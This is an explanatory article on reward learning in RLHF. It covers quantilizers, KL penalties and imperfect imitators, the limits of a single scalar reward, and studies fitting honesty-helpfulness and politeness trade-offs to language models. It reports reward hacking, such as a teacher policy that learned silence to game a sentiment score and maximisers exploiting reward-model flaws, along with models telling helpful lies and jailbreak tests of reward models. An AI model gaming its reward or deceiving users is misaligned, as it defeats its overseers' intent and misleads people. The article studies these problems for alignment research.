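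A user may also want to know the shares themselves. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90/10 split among customers would lead to a different menu than a 20/80 split. But a policy that had learned the split could simply report it. And an assistant that asks the developer how much time she has could serve nearly everyone with a single fix. Real differences in need are therefore mainly a reason to respond to context, and copying the spread is a fallback when context is missing.

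If the minority votes are mistakes, maximising the score improves on individual raters, just as a majority vote can be more reliable than a single voter. Slocum and colleagues give this as one reason full preference matching performed worse in their experiments. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data they used, and earlier researchers attributed much of that disagreement to random error.

The table compares three imaginary groups of developers. Each group votes 70/30 for the patch, but for a different reason. The last two columns give the share of developers who get the fix they need.

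| Why 30% of votes go to the repair | Same vote when asked again | Always patching | Random 70/30 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of developers need the repair | 100% | 70% | 58% |
| All need the patch, but 30% of votes are slips | 58% | 100% | 70% |
| All need the patch, but 30% consistently misread it | 100% | 100% | 70% |

A reward model would learn the same gap of 0.85 points from each group. Asking everyone again would show which group makes random slips, but most preference datasets aren't designed for this. Repeated comparisons could not distinguish a real need from a consistent misreading, because both produce the same votes, as Anna's and Beth's did even though Beth undercounted crashes. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask developers for their reasons, correct the suspected misreading or follow up on how the fixes worked out. Averaging over different groups of raters can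 also erase these distinctions before the policy's training begins.

### Sampling from the better part of human behaviour

Some proposals try to improve on typical human choices without searching for the highest possible score. The best known is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It starts from a distribution of actions that people might take, such as the fixes developers would write for a given bug report. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q* (the top tenth for a 10% quantilizer), with each action's chance proportional to how common it is.

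Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* can make any action at most 1/*q* times as probable as it was. For any cost *c* that is never negative, including costs the score ignores, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}[c]$$

Suppose one in 10,000 fixes written by developers accidentally deletes customer data, and a flaw in the reward model gives those fixes the highest scores. A maximiser would delete the data every time. A 10% quantilizer would do so at most once in 1,000 fixes. Best-of-*n* sampling from the same distribution has a similar guarantee, since choosing the highest-scoring of ten fixes makes any kind of fix at most ten times as common.

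A limit on the KL divergence gives weaker protection because it restricts an average rather than the increase in each output's probability. A 10% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the developers' fixes, but another policy with the same divergence could delete customer data in 32% of cases. This is also why rare, extreme errors in the reward model can defeat a KL penalty, as Kwa and colleagues proved.

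A quantilizer stays within the range of choices people make, but it does not preserve their proportions. If 70% of developers' fixes are patches and every patch scores higher than every repair, a 50% quantilizer writes only patches, and an 80% quantilizer writes patches 87.5% of the time.

The same cap limits how much a quantilizer can improve on people. If one developer in 10,000 would find a brilliant fix, a 10% quantilizer would find it at most once in 1,000 attempts. The wiki article *Mild optimization* makes a version of this objection: a quantilizer may fall short when good long-term outcomes are already very unlikely. The guarantee also has to cover whole sequences of actions, because an agent that picked from the top tenth separately at each of 20 steps could make some sequences 10²⁰ times as likely as they are when people act.

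The article contrasts quantilizing with satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. If the requirement is a 95% chance that the order page works, a plan with a 99.999999% chance also meets it, even if it involves rewriting the whole shop. A satisficer may also build a maximiser to do the job. A quantilizer is less likely to do so because people rarely would, and choosing at random among many acceptable actions keeps it from settling on one extreme plan.

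### Staying close to an imperfect imitator

Both a quantilizer and a KL penalty need a standard of normal behaviour, which in practice would be a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model does not guarantee staying close to people. Suppose developers never deal with a crash by switching off the order page, but an imitator gives this a probability of 1% because its training data are too limited to rule it out. A policy that matches the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it and an infinite one from the developers. A 10% quantilizer based on the imitator could switch off the page 10% of the time.

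Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program behaves like a developer until some unprecedented event occurs, then does whatever earns the highest score. It predicts developers' actions before the event as well as a program that always behaves like a developer, so no earlier data can count against it. If it is 20 bits longer than that program, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight. A policy that switches to maximising after the event therefore adds at most about 14 nats in total to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it continues.

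More training data hardly helps, because it makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet only slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem matters most when undesirable behaviour that is simple to describe earns high scores, and they expect this to be true of very capable agents that could interfere with their own rewards.

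They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. A policy trained with PPO played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, judged by a small sentiment model. The policy's total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

The policy often learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the sentiment model gave an empty reply a safe, neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because Mixtral predicted more silence once the conversation had fallen silent. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's conversations 85% of the time over those from policies with a KL limit of 10, and 89% of the time over those with a limit of 20. A limit of 10 roughly allows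 behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The policy was therefore probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them.

The experiment supports the claim that a policy can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out, at a small KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the claim that the highest-scoring behaviour is simple because it is optimal. The reward was also much cruder than a reward model trained on comparisons, which would probably penalise a silent teacher.

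As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model of the developers gives the patch a 70% probability and the repair 30%, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then writes the patch 60% of the time and the repair 30% of the time, and asks a person for help in the remaining 10% of cases. If an accurate model of the developers is among those it considers, any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the developers. Such a policy never takes an action that the developers would never take. The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, but Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build a practical version for large language models.

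## What a single score can record about competing goals

Copying and maximising both start from the reward model's score, which is a single number. A common objection to RLHF is that one number cannot represent a balance between several goals. How far this objection applies depends on how the number is computed. A learned reward model takes the whole answer as input and can in principle compute any function of it. Scalarisation combines several separate scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, usually into a weighted sum. A weighted sum rules out some balances that a learned score allows.

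### Three answers and two kinds of score

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to clear wasps from an attic. The assistant can give a full recipe for a poisonous gas, refuse, or vaguely describe a milder but still risky spray. If each answer is scored from 0 to 10, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, the recipe gets (10, 0), the refusal (0, 10) and the compromise (4, 4).

If helpfulness has weight *w* and harmlessness 1 − *w*, the recipe, the refusal and the compromise score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. Either the recipe or the refusal always scores at least 5, so the compromise never scores highest. If the score is instead the smaller of an answer's helpfulness and harmlessness values, the answers score 0, 0 and 4, and the compromise scores highest. A reward model could learn a score like this if raters judged answers as a whole and disliked any answer that failed badly on either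 goal.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. An answer is on the Pareto front if every available answer that does better on one goal does worse on another. All three answers are on the front, but no set of linear weights gives the highest score to an answer where the front bends inwards, as it does at (4, 4).

A policy that gives the recipe half the time and refuses half the time averages (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both goals. An evaluation that reports only average helpfulness and average harmlessness would rank this policy first, although every answer it gives is either dangerous or useless. Taking the smaller score for each answer before averaging gives this policy 0, whereas averaging each goal first and then taking the smaller average gives it 5. RLHF scores each answer before averaging, so a policy trained to maximize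 the smaller score would learn to give the compromise.

### Votes that no score can reproduce

No single score, however flexible, can represent some patterns of preference. Suppose developers can also roll the web shop back to last week's version, and they fall into three equal groups. The first group prefers the patch, then the repair, then the rollback. The second prefers the repair, then the rollback, then the patch. The third prefers the rollback, then the patch, then the repair. Two thirds of developers then prefer the patch to the repair, two thirds the repair to the rollback, and two thirds the rollback to the patch. Each developer is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle that no three scores can reproduce. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair.

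*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more common difficulty called hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It may be the rater's identity, instructions or mood, or the circumstances. If raters know that the shop is down but the prompt doesn't mention it, the outage is hidden context. Suppose half the comparisons come from outages. The repair wins 65% of votes on ordinary days and 14% during outages, or 39.5% overall, so the reward model scores the patch higher even on ordinary days.

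Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others. Suppose 60% of developers rank the patch first, the repair second and the rollback last, while 40% rank the repair first, the rollback second and the patch last. The last column gives the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, with the patch's score set to zero.

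| Option | Votes against patch | Votes against repair | Votes against rollback | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Repair | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Rollback | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The patch beats both alternatives head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But the reward model gives the repair the highest score, because everyone prefers it to the rollback. The model predicts that 58% of developers would choose the repair over the patch, but only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this among the known failures of Borda count that carry over to RLHF.

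The result follows from the way the scores fit the data. At the best fit, changing one option's score slightly cannot improve the predictions, which requires, for every option *a*,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b) \;=\; \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The left side adds up the option's actual vote shares against each of its rivals, so it ranks options by Borda count. The right side adds up the shares the model predicts, and this total is larger for options with higher scores. Ranking the options by score must therefore give the same order as Borda count.

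The proof assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. In practice, the pairs come from whatever a policy tends to write, which can change the winner. If nobody had compared anything with the rollback, the patch would have won by 60 to 40. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the patch's supporters claimed to prefer the rollback to the repair, the repair's Borda count would fall to 40% and the patch would win. The survey also reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a policy can write an enormous range of outputs and changes while developers are still collecting data. The theorem therefore holds exactly only in an idealised case, but it explains why a reward model can contradict a clear majority without any error in training.

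Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of raters vote against it. No method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because groups with different stakes can cast identical votes.

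If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option's value, the learned ranking matches average benefit under mild conditions. This assumption fits careless mistakes better than lasting differences in what people need. Average benefit is also not always the better guide, because it can favor the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

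### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Developers can create hidden context by merging comparisons made for different purposes. In a public dataset from Anthropic, half the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was less harmful. A reward model trained on the whole dataset is not given the question each rater was answering.

For the three answers about wasps, such data would lose most of the important information. Raters judging helpfulness prefer the recipe to the compromise and the compromise to the refusal, while raters judging harmlessness have the opposite order. If half the comparisons were about each goal, every pair would split 50/50 and all three answers would get the same score. If an excellent answer scoring (9, 9) replaced the compromise, it would get the same votes and also tie with the other two, although any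 weighted sum with substantial weight on both goals would pick it. If 60% of the comparisons were about helpfulness, the recipe would win. The share of comparisons about each goal therefore acts as a weight on that goal, even though no rater chose it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of this dataset and on both together. They then gave each model jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful help, and checked which of two answers it scored higher. They also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The "cautious" version in the table uses the 1st percentile of this distribution as the answer's score.

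| Reward model | Comparisons used | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on the merged data was worse at judging helpfulness than the helpfulness model and far easier to fool than the harmlessness model. The conflict between the two goals could also be detected from the score distributions, without anyone labelling it. In one version of the method, the text of the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

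The cautious rule works much like taking the smaller of two values. If half the raters would give the recipe 10 and half would give it 0, its cautious score is 0, while the compromise scores 4. The policy would still receive a single number, but that number would be lower for answers that do well on one goal and badly on the other. The developer again decides whether to be this cautious. The experiment measured only the scores of ready-made answers, without training a policy on them.

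Another remedy is to show the reward model the missing context. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four general language models acting as judges and two trained reward models on artificial comparisons in which the right answer depended on the user's values and preferred style. The best result rose from 42% correct with no information about the user to about 75% with a full profile of some 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, though the test included only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given just those statements. The gap suggests that current models have trouble finding the relevant facts in a long profile. The models also tended to favour style when it conflicted with values.

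### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They held that one number can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they treated learning with several rewards as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They also argued that animals have no single primary objective. For example, an animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days, and separate biological systems handle pain and hunger.

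The objection to weighted sums is correct, but a learned score does not have to be a weighted sum. An agent that scores two goals separately still needs a rule for ranking (10, 0) against (4, 4), and once a rule ranks every answer in a finite list, a single score for each answer can express that ranking. Separate rewards have a clearer advantage when priorities change, because an agent that has learned about each goal separately can adapt almost at once, while one that has seen only the total must learn again.

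Vamplew and colleagues also point to lexicographic preferences, which rank outcomes by one goal and use the other only to break ties. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × harmlessness + helpfulness produces exactly this ranking, but it fails to represent these preferences when outcomes are uncertain. A perfect answer scores 120, an equally harmless answer with one point less helpfulness scores 119, and an answer with 0 for harmlessness and 10 for helpfulness scores 10. A policy that maximises the average score would accept up to a 0.9% chance of the harmful answer to gain that one point of helpfulness, while someone who always put harmlessness first would accept no such chance.

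*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences a single reward can express. It considers preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles whose outcomes are histories. The first four conditions in the table come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, and Bowling and colleagues added the last.

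| Condition | Requirement | Example that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Finding justice and mercy impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If *A* is at least as good as *B* and *B* as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C* | The circular votes on patch, repair and rollback |
| Independence | Mixing *A* and *B* with the same chance of *C* does not change which is better | Preferring an even mix of recipe and refusal to either alone |
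| Continuity | If *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some gamble on *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B* | Putting harmlessness absolutely first |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor γ that depends only on that step | Minding a second interruption more than the first |

Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward *r* and discount γ, between 0 and 1, give every history a value *u* that satisfies

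$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and rank gambles by their average value. Here *t* is the first step and *h* is everything after it. The first four conditions are enough for a single score for a complete history, which is close to what a reward model gives a finished answer. The fifth matters when an agent receives a reward after each step that depends only on that step. If a coding assistant's second question annoys a developer three times as much as its first, such a reward cannot record the difference unless the assistant's observations include how many questions it has already asked. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that rewards of this kind cannot express some tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a task is one of them.

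Independence also means that a mixture can never score higher than both of its parts. Xiao and colleagues therefore needed a bonus based on the policy's own probabilities to reproduce a 70/30 split.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that expressing a goal as a reward forces it to fit these conditions and leaves out values that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. Data collection can hide this loss, as it did when Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs that raters had declined to compare.

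### When designers set the weights

Many developers use weighted sums, but fixing the weights before training can produce a policy that serves users with different priorities poorly. Suppose a developer gives helpfulness 60% of the weight and trains with a weak KL penalty. The policy almost always gives the wasp recipe, which scores 6 points under the developer's weights. For a school that gives harmlessness 60% of the weight, the recipe scores 4 points and the refusal scores 6. Gans (2026) calls this kind of loss a capability tax in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* and proves that it occurs when the KL penalty is weak enough and the two sets of weights favour different answers.

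The comparison is with an ideal system that keeps the untrained policy's full range of answers, learns each user's weights and always picks the best answer for them. A real system would have to generate and score many candidates, which takes time and computing power. Gans also shows that training the policy towards one objective helps on average if the objective never changes and the reward measures it accurately. The tax results from the same concentration that causes preference collapse, and a stronger KL penalty reduces it.

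The chosen weights do not fully determine the resulting balance either. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a simple rule for a small training step of size η. The average reward for goal *m* changes by approximately

$$\Delta \bar r_m \;\approx\; \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,\, s)$$

where *s* is the combined score and the covariance is over the policy's current answers to each prompt, averaged across prompts. A goal improves if the answers with higher combined scores also tend to do better on that goal. If an easier goal dominates the combined score, a harder goal can decline while the total rises.

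In their main experiment, Lu and Jiang trained three small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, clearly and concisely. They compared nine existing ways of combining rewards with one of their own. In 19 of the 30 runs, one goal fell well below its peak while another improved, and the goal that fell was always accuracy. One model finished at 53.5% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone, but at 35.9% when trained for all three goals with a plain weighted sum. All but one of the 19 cases involved the two Qwen2.5 models, while the newer Qwen3 model usually improved on all three goals. The same training method can therefore produce different balances between goals in different base models, which gives some support to the view that pretraining matters.

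The covariance rule does not explain every decline, because it describes a single training step and not where training ends. Accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the combined score was hardly ever negative. Lu and Jiang's remedy raises a goal's weight when its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but accuracy then made up 74% of the total weight and the answers became less concise, so the remedy protected accuracy partly by changing the trade-off. Side effects can also reach goals outside the combined score. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, found that steering a model on one value often shifted its judgements about others, though they count any linked change as a tax, including welcome ones.

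*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) presents LambdaMix, a method that lets users change the weights on goals such as harmlessness and helpfulness without retraining. LambdaMix leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each goal. During training, each choice of weights determines both the mixture of adapters that writes the answers and the importance of each reward.

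On a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, varying the weights across eleven settings changed average helpfulness by up to 1.93 points and average harmlessness by up to 1.98. Stating the weights in the prompt, the most responsive alternative of its type on that model, changed them by only 0.30 and 0.38. The range was much narrower on a 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.79 and 0.32. Average scores nearly always moved in the requested direction, but scores for individual answers did not always do so. For a question about manipulative marketing, the answer with equal weights scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 5.8 for harmlessness, while the answer with all the weight on helpfulness scored 8.0 and 7.8. Learned models produced all these scores, so the experiment does not show how people would judge the change.

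LambdaMix divides each reward by its spread among the answers to the same prompt before applying the weights, so equal weights don't necessarily make one point of helpfulness worth one point of harmlessness. If helpfulness has a spread of 2 points on one prompt and harmlessness has a spread of 0.5, equal weights make a point of harmlessness worth four points of helpfulness. On another prompt, a point of helpfulness could be worth four points of harmlessness.

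Karouzos and Aletras take the weights as given, and Lu and Jiang set or adjust theirs without consulting raters. A policy that follows such weights reproduces the designer's or user's instructions, even if the separate scores come from human comparisons. To make the weights reflect people's trade-offs, a developer could show raters pairs of answers that differ in both helpfulness and harmlessness, ask which they prefer overall, and fit the weights to their choices, as in the calculation of 30 minutes of review per prevented crash. Weights fitted this way still could never select the compromise about wasps. If raters preferred it to both the recipe and the refusal, the developer would need a reward model fitted to their judgements of whole answers.

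## Tests that compare policies with people

Researchers can fit weights to a trained policy's choices, as developers can to raters' choices, and then compare how the policy and people balance competing goals. Three studies have done this, or something close to it, for honesty versus helpfulness, frankness versus kindness, and price versus quality.

### One choice model for people and machines

The experimenter first creates situations in which two goals conflict. If the true remark is always also the most helpful one, a speaker who cares only about truth and a speaker who cares only about helpfulness will talk alike. After recording many choices, the experimenter looks for the weights that make those choices most probable under a formula such as

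$$P(u) \;\propto\; e^{\,\kappa\,[\,\lambda\,A(u)\; +\; (1-\lambda)\,B(u)\,]}$$

Here *A*(*u*) and *B*(*u*) measure how well option *u* serves each goal, λ is the weight on the first goal, and κ measures how consistently the chooser picks the better option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model again, with κ times the bracketed expression as the score. The same calculation can estimate other trade-off rates, such as the price a chooser puts on time or discomfort.

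The formula separates the trade-off rate from the spread of choices. The imaginary policy whose weights were all ten times the developers' would have the same λ as the developers but a κ ten times as high. However, λ depends on the units of the two goals, so values from different studies can't be compared. The calculation also produces a λ for a chooser that ignores both goals.

### A guide who may lie about mushrooms

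In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) gave language models a game that psychologists had already used with people. The models date from 2023, so the results are outdated as a guide to what AI can do, but they are still useful here because the study tested two models both before and after training on human preferences.

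The language model plays a guide in a forest where tourists pick mushrooms. Every colour and pattern has a score, and a mushroom's tastiness is the sum of its two scores. Suppose green adds 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spots add 1, a solid cap 0 and stripes −1. A tourist who doesn't know the scores must choose between a spotted red mushroom (1 point), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The guide may make one remark about one feature. "Spots are worth +1" is true and helpful. "Spots are worth +2" is false, but it makes the tourist more likely to pick the best mushroom. "Green is worth +2" is true but useless, because none of the three is green.

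Liu and colleagues scored a remark's honesty as 1 if it was true and −1 if it was false. They scored its helpfulness as the average tastiness of the mushroom that a trusting tourist would pick after hearing it. A speaker's total score for a remark is λ times helpfulness plus (1 − λ) times honesty. Replacing a true remark with a lie therefore costs 2(1 − λ), and each extra point of tastiness gains λ, so the speaker is indifferent when the lie improves the tourist's result by

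$$\frac{2(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

points. A guide with a λ of 0.5 would lie to gain more than two points of tastiness, and one with a λ of 0.8 would lie to gain more than half a point.

In the first experiment, the guide could choose among 30 remarks, each pairing one of six features with one of five possible values. Six of the 30 were true, so a guide choosing at random would tell the truth 20% of the time. The table shows the models before and after their makers trained them to be assistants. All columns except the last describe answers given without step-by-step reasoning.

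| Model | True remarks | Helpful remarks | κ | λ | λ with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 41% | 51% | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2, chat | 59% | 74% | 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral, base | 63% | 61% | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral, Instruct | 91% | 72% | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF improved both honesty and helpfulness. The fitted weights suggest that this happened because the models became less random. κ rose in both models, and a less random speaker can be both more truthful and more helpful without changing how it weighs the two. Without reasoning, λ rose by 0.12 in Llama and fell by 0.05 in Mixtral, so the models did not move towards a common balance.

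Neither pair isolates the effect of a learned reward model. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mixtral Instruct was fine-tuned on instructions and then trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one that scored helpfulness and one that scored safety. Training used the safety score if the developers had marked the prompt as risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and otherwise used the helpfulness score. A question about harmless mushrooms would presumably have come under the helpfulness model, but the developers chose the rule and its threshold. The chat model had also learned from example answers before any reinforcement learning, so the change in λ from 0.56 to 0.68 has several possible causes.

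The comparison also has practical weaknesses. Liu and colleagues discarded replies in the wrong format, which removed 38% of Mixtral Instruct's replies and 33% of Llama 2 chat's, compared with 20% and 3% for their base models. When a base model gave too few usable replies, they added the opening words of a typical answer to its prompt, so the prompts before and after training were not always the same.

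#### Lies and mistakes

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised λ in both pairs. Liu and colleagues found extremely strong evidence of this rise in four of the seven models they studied. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo hardly changed, and neither lied in the first experiment, with or without reasoning. They made helpful remarks about 90% of the time, which shows that the game seldom required a lie.

Some of the apparent willingness to lie may be confusion. In one sample answer, Mixtral Instruct tried to steer the tourist to a spotted green mushroom by saying that green was worth +1. Green was worth −1 and spots +2, for a total of +1, so the model seems to have given the colour the whole mushroom's score. Saying truthfully that spots were worth +2 would have pointed to the same mushroom more strongly. In another sample, Llama 2 chat recommended a striped red mushroom by falsely claiming that stripes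 were worth +2. That claim also favoured a worse mushroom, striped green, whereas the true score for red would have singled out the striped red one. Liu and colleagues noticed that Llama often miscalculated, but considered its priority clear from its stated reasoning. Its stated aim was to help, but in both samples a true statement would have helped more, so the false ones didn't trade honesty for helpfulness.

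#### Saying a false remark or staying silent

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues made the conflict harder to avoid by giving each model a ready-made remark and asking whether it would say it or stay silent. Without reasoning, the base version of Llama 2 said every remark and the chat version said none, so λ was not worth fitting for either. Because the base version said every remark, its figures describe the whole set, of which 31% were true and 59% were helpful. These percentages are a baseline for the other rows.

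| Model | Remarks it said | Of these, true | Of these, helpful | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 100% | 31% | 59% | – |
| Llama 2, base, with reasoning | 67% | 30% | 59% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2, chat, with reasoning | 57% | 31% | 56% | 0.85 |
| Mixtral, base | 75% | 30% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Mixtral, Instruct | 43% | 76% | 61% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with reasoning | 19% | 94% | 79% | 0.06 |

Base Mixtral apparently spoke without regard to either goal, since the remarks it made were no more helpful than the full set. Its fitted λ was still 1, which should describe a guide who cares only about helping. The fit probably produced this value because most remarks were false but, on average, making one left tourists better off than silence. A guide who makes most of the remarks therefore looks like one who values only helpfulness. Llama's fall from 1.00 to 0.85 is equally weak evidence of how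 it weighs the two goals, because the chat version was just as indiscriminate.

Mixtral's behavior did change with training. Afterward, 76% of its remarks were true, while the share that were helpful stayed about the same. It had learned to give weight to truth, either from example answers or through DPO. But λ can mislead even for Mixtral. When Liu and colleagues told Mixtral Instruct to say only true things and let it reason, the share of true remarks rose from 56% to 76%, yet its λ also rose, from 0.05 to 0.35, which would suggest that it gave honesty less weight.

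#### GPT-4 Turbo and people

In the earlier experiment with people, participants used a slider to choose between saying the remark and staying silent. With neutral instructions, they were more willing to say something false the more helpful it was. GPT-4 Turbo refused false remarks however helpful they were, though the helpfulness of true remarks did affect its choices. In one case, the false remark "Red is worth −1" would have steered the tourist away from the worst mushroom. The model chose silence, partly because a wrong fact "could mislead the tourists in different circumstances".

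GPT-4 Turbo did say helpful falsehoods when the instructions put the tourist's choice first and allowed lying. Its λ rose from 0.06 to 0.75, and its pattern of answers then resembled people's pattern without such instructions. Its responses, which Liu and colleagues call remarkably human-like, shifted in the same direction as people's when the instructions changed, but its balance under neutral instructions was different from theirs. Liu and colleagues compared people and GPT-4 Turbo by the shape of their response curves and did not report a human λ, so the size of the difference is unclear.

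The difference may not be a failure. People playing a mushroom game know that their choices have no real consequences, whereas an assistant that tells white lies to millions of users would soon lose their trust. The formula also cannot represent the concern about later tourists in GPT-4 Turbo's output, because it scores only one choice by one tourist.

### Frankness and kindness about a bad cake

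Polite speech is a more familiar test. Suppose a friend asks about a cake that deserves one star out of five. *Terrible* would be accurate, *good* would be kind, and *not amazing* falls in between. *The alignment model of indirect communication* describes a simple way to score such remarks, as a weighted sum of how well a remark informs the listener and how much it pleases her. The information term is the logarithm of the probability that she infers the true rating, and the kindness term is the average rating she infers. The scores below use invented figures, with γ as the weight on information and 1 − γ as the weight on kindness.

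| Remark | Chance she infers one star | Average stars she infers | Score, γ = 0.9 | Score, γ = 0.5 | Score, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 90% | 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| "Not amazing" | 25% | 2.5 | −1.00 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| "Good" | 1% | 4.2 | −3.72 | −0.20 | 1.56 |

The best remark changes from "terrible" to "not amazing" and then to "good" as the speaker gives more weight to kindness. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) added looking good as a third goal, alongside honesty and kindness. A speaker may say "not amazing" partly so that her friend will think she is both honest and considerate. The model with all three goals predicted people's choices better than versions with fewer goals.

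The full model has a weight for each of the three goals and another number, φ, for the impression the speaker wants to give. φ ranges from 0, if she wants to seem purely kind, to 1, if she wants to seem purely informative. Her actual weight on information may differ from φ. Murthy and colleagues fitted this model to language models and compared the results with Yoon and colleagues' human data. Participants in the human study received one of three goals and then chose among eight remarks.

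| Goal given to people | φ | Weight on how they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Be kind | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Be both | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Even people trying to be informative wanted to seem about equally informative and kind. Changing the goal from being informative to being kind lowered φ by only 0.12. People with both goals often described bad work indirectly, which spared the listener's feelings but still hinted that the work was bad.

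Murthy and colleagues gave the language models the same stories about cakes, poems and presentations. They also asked each model they fitted whether someone who held a given opinion would think the cake was, say, "not amazing". They used the answers to estimate how the model understood the words, so that they would not mistake an unusual understanding of a word for an unusual value. As a check, they predicted answers from the commercial models that they had left out of the fitting. The average squared error was 0.03, half the error from parameters drawn at random. The fitted parameters therefore capture some of what determines the models' answers, though probably not all of it.

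#### Larger shifts under instructions

Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shifted in the expected directions when told to be informative, kind or both, but much further than people did. When told to be informative, they put far more weight on seeming informative than people with the same goal did. Telling them to be kind shifted this weight sharply in the opposite direction. Across the three goals, the models' weight on actually being informative followed much the same pattern as people's, but their weights on kindness and appearance did not.

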